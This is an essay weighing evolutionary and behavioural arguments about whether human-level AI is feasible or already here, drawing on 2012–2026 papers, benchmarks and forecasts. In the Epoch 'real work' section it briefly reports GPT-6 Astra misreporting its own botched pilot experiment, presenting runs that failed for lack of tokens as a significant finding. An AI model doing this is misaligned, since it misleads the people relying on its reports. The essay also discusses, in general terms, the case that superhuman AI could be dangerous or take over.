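Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that there are two quite different ways to get from evolution to engineering. One, the *argument from problem difficulty*, treats evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
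3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom take the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. Accepting the third requires some confidence in engineers, which has to come from somewhere other than evolution. But if you trust AI researchers to find clever tricks for almost any problem, you can expect them to succeed even at things that are extremely hard to evolve, and then you don't need the argument from evolution. The argument is therefore most useful to people who are moderately confident in engineers.

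The other version, the *argument from evolutionary algorithms*, keeps the first two premises but relies on computing power instead of engineers' ingenuity. An evolutionary or genetic algorithm is a program that makes many randomly altered copies of a design, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. The extra premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to do as much selection, in a reasonable time, as natural selection did to produce humans. We can try to check this premise by calculation, which we can't do with a vague trust in engineers.

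### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom consider only the evolution that followed the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip most of what came before. Computers run on electricity, for example, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. Testing usually takes the most computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a brain plausibly means running it, so they count neurons rather than animals.

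The world contains about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom add another factor of ten for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and everything else, which brings the total to 10^25. Humans add very little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons among them.

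To get through a billion years in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life. The number of operations it must perform per second is therefore

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c$$

where $c$ is the number of operations per second needed to simulate one neuron at its normal speed. That depends on how much detail the simulation needs:

| Model of the neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | Operations per second in total |
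|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
| Neuron with many separate compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure agrees with the table, but the lower one looks like a slip, since their own inputs give about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take about 120 years to get from there to 10^34 and nearly 190 to reach 10^44.

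Engineers, however, could be less wasteful than evolution. Natural selection favors many traits besides intelligence. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to grow up, and in a very dangerous environment it may die before it benefits from being clever. Much of the selection in the history of life acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a mediocre design that a human would notice and abandon. An engineer could avoid all of this by testing directly for reasoning and problem-solving and gradually making the tests harder.

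Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" (factors of ten), and this uncertainty matters far more than anything else in the calculation. Removing 25 factors of ten from 10^34 leaves 10^9, which an ordinary phone can manage, but removing 5 from 10^44 leaves 10^39, which is hopeless. Simulating a world for the creatures to live in would also take computation. The amount might be small if abstract puzzles are enough, or impossibly large if the world has to be physically accurate down to the atom. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the savings would be enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work, and that seems right given what they could show in 2012. But the calculation gives no good reason to think that AI is infeasible, since it covers only one way of building AI, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

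### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Both versions also need the premise that human intelligence was non-hard for evolution to produce. The fact that we evolved doesn't establish this, though it is the natural evidence to cite. Two possibilities that Shulman and Bostrom describe help show why. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence.

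Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes could never have been observed. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar that bats use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it here is good evidence that it is not. Finding intelligence here does not give us the same evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

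How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from the fact that you exist. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

According to the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1% chance if it landed tails. So once you see that your room is one of the first ten, heads is 100 times as likely as tails.

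Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The room number favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

The two assumptions give very different results when applied to evolution. Under SSA, if the reference class is "evolved intelligent beings", the fact that we evolved doesn't favour either hypothesis, because all such beings find that they evolved whichever hypothesis is true. Under SIA, the odds shift by a factor of 10^1000 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence, because it leads to that many more planets with people like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should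 still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false.

SIA does not imply that intelligence is as easy as possible to evolve, though. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, fewer civilisations would arise as late in their planet's life as ours did, and aliens might have settled the Earth before we could evolve.

Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA, and anyone who accepts it can regard the premise as secure. But SIA has some very strange consequences. If you give any probability at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA implies that you should be certain it does. We probably shouldn't rely much here on an assumption that can settle a question about the evolution of brains with almost no evidence about brains. The more useful evidence comes from details of the history of life that selection effects cannot explain.

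### Octopuses, crows and lucky planets

Intelligent observers will always find that every ability they needed evolved at least once among their ancestors. But they won't necessarily find the same ability in distant relatives. So if an ability evolved several times independently, it is probably not extremely hard to evolve.

Quite a lot of animal intelligence passes this test. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus fails several times to get into a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, then returns and pulls out the cork. Crows split from our lineage about 300 million years ago, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, to get at a bucket of food. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago.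 According to Moravec, some elephants were given bells to stop them raiding plantations at night, and they stuffed the bells with mud.

This counts against the idea that memory, learning and tool use are extremely rare, but the evidence has gaps. Octopus brains may be good at what they do without being something evolution could expand into a human mind, just as nobody could turn a chess program into a scientist by scaling it up. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so comparing them can't show whether neurons were very hard to evolve or whether that ancestor's were unusually easy to build on. No other living species has reached the human level, perhaps because it is hard to reach, or perhaps because the first species to reach it takes over the niche and drives its closest rivals to extinction.

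The timing of evolution provides a second kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that human evolution had involved one or more *hard steps*, meaning necessary steps that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of getting through $n$ of these by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. So among the lucky planets that get through all of them before their time $T$ runs out, the fraction that have finished by time $t$ is

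$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Humans evolved about four fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, then among planets where it evolves before habitability ends, 0.8^7, or about 21%, would finish as early as we did, so our timing would be unremarkable. With twenty steps, the figure is about 1%, and with a hundred it is about two in ten billion. Human evolution therefore probably did not depend on a very long series of hard steps. Carter first proposed one or two. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised his number after scientists had shortened their estimates of how long the Earth will remain habitable.

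The same reasoning provides almost no information about how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which a person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours each. Among people who succeed, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, a quarter or a third of an hour. Even a lock that normally took a million years would seem to take about as long as the other hard ones, because anyone who spent longer on it would run out of time.

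Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, ran this reasoning in reverse. They used the dates of steps such as the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence to estimate how long such steps would usually take. In a model with these three steps, they initially gave a 27% probability to rates at which an Earth-like planet would have more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Adding the dates lowered that probability to about 0.2%. The estimated rarity of intelligence depends heavily on how long they initially allow the steps to take, and accepting SIA would reverse the result. But on this model, the fossil record is some evidence against very easy evolution and hardly any against extremely hard evolution.

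Others doubt that there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that humans appeared late because conditions on Earth did not allow them sooner. Animals, for instance, may have had to wait for enough oxygen. Some steps may look unique only because other lineages that took them died out, or because the first lineage to take them prevented others from doing so. Mills and colleagues say that they offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response to their paper, defends a model with roughly three to nine hard steps as a reasonable fit to most of the facts about timing.

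Much of this dispute doesn't matter for AI. If the unlikely steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still easy to build, because engineers don't need to make cells. Luck matters here only if the evolution of brains depended on it. Octopuses and crows suggest that getting from the first nervous systems to fairly clever animals didn't take much luck, but the evolution of neurons themselves, or the last stretch to humans, may have.

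### Soares's short list

Soares's argument in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* is about that last stretch. He notes that the genus *Homo* branched off only 2.8 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is a little over 100,000 generations, a very short time for natural selection to produce anything complicated from scratch. He concludes that whatever separates humans from less intelligent species "is not extremely complicated", and that its building blocks must already have been present in chimpanzees. His short list of key insights is based on this reasoning.

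The hard-steps model partly supports him. Hard steps should fall hundreds of millions of years apart, so two of them in the six million years since our split from chimpanzees would be a remarkable coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in that time.

Even one hard step may be a problem for the argument, however. One of the two hard steps on Carter's original list was "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidates and found *Homo sapiens* on all of them, although they doubt that humans are so special. The speed of the breakthrough is no evidence against its being a lucky accident, because an unlikely step can happen quickly after a long wait.

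Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that a step completed within a few tens of millions of years of becoming possible would be good evidence that it isn't extremely hard. The breakthrough would meet that standard if it had become possible only six million years ago, when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the split marks only the point where our closest living relatives branched off, and they have had the same six million years without making the breakthrough. For all we know, it had been possible since the first monkeys, or the first mammals.

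So the short time is better evidence that the list is short than that anyone can find what is on it. A twenty-character password is also short, but it is very hard to guess. Engineers do have an advantage over someone guessing passwords, because they can study brains that already work.

The list is also short only for someone who already has the equivalent of a chimpanzee. Soares anticipates this objection, arguing that dolphins are intelligent enough to suggest that the building blocks go back to the mouse-sized ancestor we share with them, and that rapid advances in AI make it hard to believe that replicating mouse-level intelligence will take many centuries. The reply is sensible, but much of its support comes from progress with machines rather than from evolution. In the 1970s Moravec had found that seeing, hearing and common sense were the hardest things to automate. All three come naturally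 to humans, and at least the first two come naturally to mice.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats MIRI's point that humans have no separate modules for modern skills, using handaxes and nuclear reactors as examples. This argument doesn't depend on dates. It gives us good reason to think there is some common pattern to discover, but we can't infer from it how complicated the pattern is.

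### Could a computer do what a brain does?

The evolution of human intelligence would not show that it can be engineered if brains did something that no machine could do. Soares replies that brains are physical systems. If certain versions of the Church–Turing thesis are true, a computer can in principle reproduce how any physical system turns inputs into outputs. He adds that even if humans have something a computer can't have, such as conscious experience, this matters only if it stops us from building machines that solve problems.

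Chalmers makes a fuller case, which he calls the emulation argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. He then answers the best-known objections. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can imitate, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus holds that it does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that the brain could still be some sort of mechanism on either view, in which case we might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle argues that a perfect simulation might still lack a real mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. That seems to be the right definition for an argument about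 danger, because a machine that could outwit everyone could be dangerous even if it understood nothing.

The main remaining objection is that something non-physical affects what the brain does and that no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this but does not consider the question entirely settled.

The emulation argument also avoids the selection effect. Even if human intelligence was a one-in-10^1000 accident, we have billions of working examples to study. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to critics, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument only "a secondary role" behind emulation, because of the selection effect and because evolution might have needed more complexity than we could reproduce.

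### What AI companies did instead

AI companies have built their broadest systems so far by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, pictures and computer code, most of it made by people, and then training them further on particular kinds of task. They did this without re-running evolution or simulating a brain. In 2010, Chalmers listed machine learning as one of four possible routes to AI, along with brain emulation, artificial evolution and writing the program by hand.

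This makes the evolutionary argument much less important. People used it to argue that a machine could have broad abilities before any such machine existed. A single model can now write software, translate between languages and prove theorems, so we can study the machine directly. Developers also built such models without repeating evolution, which would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

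But the success of these systems does not show that the old premise was true. If Hard Intelligence were correct and ours were the one planet in 10^1000 that got lucky, we would still write books and computer programs, and we could still train machines on them. This training data contains much of what human brains and thousands of years of culture have worked out, so the machines don't have to discover it all again. Only a species that is already intelligent can take this shortcut, so we learn little from it about how hard intelligence is to find from scratch.

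Soares's short list looks about half right in hindsight. Engineers did get broad abilities without centuries of work, but mostly not through insights into how intelligence works. According to the supplement, attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends, and the field then advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs. People can apparently build a general problem-solver without knowing how it solves problems. Yudkowsky and Soares still think intelligence is understandable in principle, but the supplement says their book's core arguments don't depend on this.

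The evolutionary argument is still somewhat persuasive to people who think current AI systems lack something important, such as the human ability to learn an unfamiliar job from modest experience. Humans show that a physical system can have that ability, and the intelligence of some other animals makes it less likely that the ability depends on a long run of luck. But neither fact shows that training on more human-made data will produce it.

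## Whether machines will have the ability soon, or have it already

An existence proof shows that something is possible but doesn't show when it will happen. Birds were flying about 150 million years before anyone built an aeroplane, and a Roman could have correctly inferred from them that flying machines were possible without knowing when to expect one. Soares wrote in 2015 that researchers at MIRI tended to lack strong beliefs about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. He thought superintelligence might come within a few decades and would almost surely come within a century or two, barring catastrophe.

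The human brain can help estimate when machines will have the ability, but only as a standard for how fast computers need to be. In 1976 Moravec thought computers needed to become a hundred thousand to a million times faster to match it. At the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, ten times faster every 6.7 years, that would take between 33 and 40 years, so the hardware should have been ready between about 2010 and 2016. If computers had improved half as fast, the same increase in speed would have taken until between 2043 and 2056.

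Anyone who expects general AI soon therefore needs evidence about machines, such as what they can do now and how quickly they are improving. Some people think general AI already exists.

### The case that general AI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argue that it does, at least in the form of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. They start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they require both breadth (abilities in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each).

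They then argue that general intelligence does not have to work the way a brain works. It also does not have to be perfect, cover every task, or exceed human ability, since no person meets those requirements. Even experts make mistakes in their own fields.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people who chatted by text with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, judged it to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The middle level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think the leading models had reached the first two levels by early 2026.

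Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the way we judge other people. We go by how people talk and solve problems, and the evidence accumulates without any single test being decisive. We do not "peer inside their heads to verify understanding," as the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes Chen and colleagues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

They also answer many objections. LLMs make things up, but humans also have false memories and often assert them confidently. LLMs need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to get good can play just as well as one who took a year. They argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Nor does it require setting one's own goals, since an Oracle of Delphi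 that gave accurate answers whenever someone asked would still be intelligent.

Like the bare inference, this argument starts from the premise that humans have general intelligence, but Chen and colleagues use the human case as a standard for measuring existing machines. That seems a better use for it than predicting future ones. They set aside LeCun's view that nobody has general intelligence as too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

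### Whether the same tests work for machines

Several critics object to inferring ability from behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, notes that a large enough look-up table could give a suitable reply to anything anyone typed without having any intelligence. Such a table might not fit in the universe, so we are unlikely to meet one. He makes a more useful point about evidence with the example of fruit in a grocery store. A glance is normally enough to tell you that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he argues, it is not a bias to take into account that an answer came from a human brain when judging intelligence.

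We can infer a great deal about a person's general abilities from a small sample because we know from long experience which abilities go together in people. Someone who can explain contract law can almost certainly also plan a holiday and notice when they have misunderstood a question. A machine's abilities may go together differently, as they did in Deep Blue, which could only play chess. So passing the bar exam is weaker evidence that a machine could run a law practice than that a person could. The machine might still be able to do it, but someone would have to check.

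Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make a similar complaint about benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models. They say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar settings, whereas benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers can train a model on the benchmark itself or on close imitations of it. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues compare LLMs to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In one experiment the paper describes, LLMs and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings.

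Some of their other evidence has become less convincing, though their worry about reliability has held up better. They played down AI's proofs of open problems, partly because some of the problems were obscure. But in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. They also cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that estimate may reflect how slowly firms change as much as what the models can do.

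Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and LLMs as black boxes, though only people are. Vannacci argues that we know how LLMs work, because engineers built them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without appeal to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain.

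No machine could pass this test, because whatever a machine does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained every human thought by the firing of neurons, people would fail it too. "Engineers trained it to predict tokens" describes how the model came about, much as "natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants" describes how we came about, but neither explains how anyone solves an equation. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers who wrote the *Nature* article, says in Johnson's summary that people built these systems without understanding why they succeeded.

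In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) thinks the question rests on a bad definition of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics or science, he says, is only a result of this capacity. He argues that a definition that lists tasks doesn't distinguish real intelligence from imitation, just as defining gold as "a yellow metal" doesn't distinguish it from pyrite. Feser holds that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods could only ever produce an illusion of magic, however convincing.

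The comparison fails in the respect that matters for the danger argument. A magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, but a program that appears to prove a theorem has produced a proof that anyone can check. If Feser is right, machines will never be intelligent in his sense, but they might still do everything that intelligence lets people do. As one reader comments under his post, if computers could develop new technologies to wipe out humanity, it would hardly matter whether they were "really" intelligent.

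### Why the experts give different dates

Two weeks before the *Nature* article appeared, some of the field's leaders disagreed about the same question at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Demis Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI. He thought AGI was five to ten years away, with a 50% chance within the decade, and that it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He wanted models to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, have better long-term memory, and reason and plan better. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two.

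Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Hassabis uses it to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. No individual human has all of those, and Chen and colleagues compare machines with individual people. So they and Hassabis could agree about what current models can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

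LeCun's disagreement is more substantial. He said at Davos that LLMs have succeeded because "language is easy", and that they will never reach human-level intelligence. He said we have systems that can pass the bar exam but no domestic robots. In his view, LLMs lack a world model, which would let them predict the consequences of their actions and so plan. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, which LLMs can do. Experiments can test whether answering such questions in text carries over to acting in the world.

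Others shared LeCun's doubt that larger versions of current models would be enough. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question covered only current approaches, and developers can adopt new ones.

By late 2026 more people were willing to say that AGI had arrived, or nearly had. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was here. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was a little more cautious, calling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that you can do with a computer. As he says, this leaves out most actual jobs, in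 which using a computer is only one task among many. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense and not in another. If so, it is more informative to find out which jobs the machines can do.

### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance work to a professional standard. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that helped develop the index, compare each AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

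When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though some of the improvement may have come from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The rate had doubled four times in just over a year. It can't double twice more, since it can't exceed 100%, but it has risen much faster than most technologies improve.

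The model still fails on most of the projects. But the projects come from many trades, and probably no single freelancer could do 99 of them to a professional standard. A success rate of 41.3% is therefore arguably superhuman in breadth by Chen and colleagues' standard, which compares machines with individual people, though it falls well short of Hassabis's standard, which requires everything that any human can do.

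*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a different test. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards that staff apply to each other. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. In October 2026 the best two models averaged 65%.

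The models generally did well at clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, and worse at open-ended ones that required judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1, asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples, produced one with far too much information.

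A month later Epoch tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two reached the contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The lack of passes makes the models look less capable than they are, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task on the grounds that Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. If Epoch removes tasks as soon as models master them, the models will always seem to fail everything.

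Both tests measure what a model can do when it is tested. Neither directly measures whether it can learn on the job, which is one of the abilities Hassabis thinks is missing. A competent plumber would also fail Epoch's tasks, but might pass after a year or two of training and practice. A model that could do less at first but learned on the job might therefore be closer to human generality.

### The record of forecasts

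Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

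| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

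(The third row measures length by how long the task takes a human.) Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most. The largest miss he found was in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI's computer-checked solution came about 28 years earlier.

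Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid progress that many readers took for science fiction, did well by comparison. Todd says events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it would probably take six to eighteen. Amodei's prediction about software developers is for January 2027, and by the same rule it might not come true until 2029.

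Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing whether the faster progress after 2024 would last. He often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. A score that keeps doubling is on course to go from 10% to 20% in the time it took to go from 2% to 4%, but someone who thinks in percentage points will expect it to reach only 12%.

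This record is a good reason to expect AI advances sooner than forecasters say, at least for the kinds of advances they were forecasting. But most of those forecasts were about tests with clear right answers, where Hong and colleagues also found the models strongest. According to Todd, forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until people agree on what would count as AGI, so we might never find out how good those forecasts are.

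### General machines without a catastrophe

If Chen and colleagues are right, machines have had general intelligence since at least early 2026, and people use those machines every day, yet there has been no existential catastrophe. General intelligence in a machine would then not be enough to cause one, or at least not quickly. This would be a better counterexample to the bare inference than the possible worlds that refute it, because it would be the actual world.

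The absence of harm so far is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, because a threat can exist for a long time before any harm occurs. Someone who has smoked for a year without getting cancer has not shown that smoking is safe. The evidence is also subject to an observation selection effect, since nobody would be left to observe that a machine had caused human extinction.

If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are instead right that current models are not general, then a person who thinks general machines will be dangerous needs to say which missing ability would make them so. The answer affects both when such machines might arrive and how dangerous they would be. If the missing ability is learning from a few examples, supplying it might produce a system that learns very fast but has no goals of its own. If it is having persistent goals, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list, then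 any AGI will by definition be an agent, and a large part of the case for danger will already apply to it. The philosopher Will Conner similarly suggests at Daily Nous that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations.

Someone could therefore cheat, perhaps without noticing, by using an easy definition of AGI to show that it is here and a demanding one to show that it is dangerous. Chen and colleagues' definition includes an oracle that only answers questions, so proving that AGI exists by that definition would not prove that any machine has goals.

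In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they usually avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" because it could mean several things. In August 2025 they guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child, since it may have memorised many shallow patterns where a child uses deeper ones. They thought closing the gap might take only a little more scale, one new algorithm, or four more breakthroughs, and that nobody knows which. But they say that their argument does not depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" a general intelligence, and they would not think it refuted if AGI arrived in 2026 and nothing terrible happened, because the danger they describe comes from machines that surpass people.

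This is a fair reply, and it means that when general AI will arrive and when AI will become dangerous are separate questions. Dangerous AI could come first, if a system with a narrow range of skills became good enough at hacking or designing viruses. It could also come much later, if machines stayed near the level of a competent employee for decades. Evidence that AGI is here, or five years away, bears on the chance of a takeover only when combined with a view about how long machines will take to go from matching people to surpassing them. The supplement notes that there was no exact day when chess programs reached the human level, but they had reached it by the time they could crush the world champion.

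## Whether machines would go far beyond the human level

Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger comes from machines that surpass people, and the existence of people is only indirect evidence about such machines. The human brain weighs about three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, yet it can do physics and plan wars, so the laws of nature allow at least that much intelligence. Human intelligence would be the upper limit only if natural selection had stopped at the limit of what is possible, and we have no reason to think it did. Natural selection worked under constraints that a data centre doesn't face, since a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and a brain has to get by on whatever food its owner can find.

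Bostrom has suggested that humans may be close to the *least* intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. A species that was slowly getting cleverer would presumably start one about as soon as it was clever enough.

### Speed, copies and better reasoning

In his essay for MIRI, Soares compares the idea that human reasoning is already perfect to the idea that no aeroplane could outpace a bird. His clearest example is speed. Nerve signals travel at most about 100 metres per second, roughly a million times slower than signals in a wire. Soares thinks physics probably allows a simulation of a human brain to run at thousands of times normal speed. At a thousand times normal speed, it would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours.

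Some people object that faster thinking wouldn't help science much because scientists mostly wait for experiments. Soares replies that scientists could speed up many interesting experiments, and that a team running a thousand times faster would surely outperform the same team at normal speed, partly because it could quickly invent better tools. This seems right, but the advantage may be much smaller than a thousandfold. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for results. The fast team would finish the thinking in about three days but still have to wait a year, so it would be only ten times faster overall, though that would still be an enormous lead in an arms race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accordingly predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development.

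Another advantage of machines is that people can copy them. Training a surgeon produces one surgeon, but a company that has trained one model can run as many copies as its hardware allows. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year. A thousand artificial researchers would become 625,000 after two years, though they would probably share many blind spots.

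Soares also expects machines that reason better than people even at the same speed, because they use their computing resources more effectively. He says less in defence of this claim, which is the one some people deny.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

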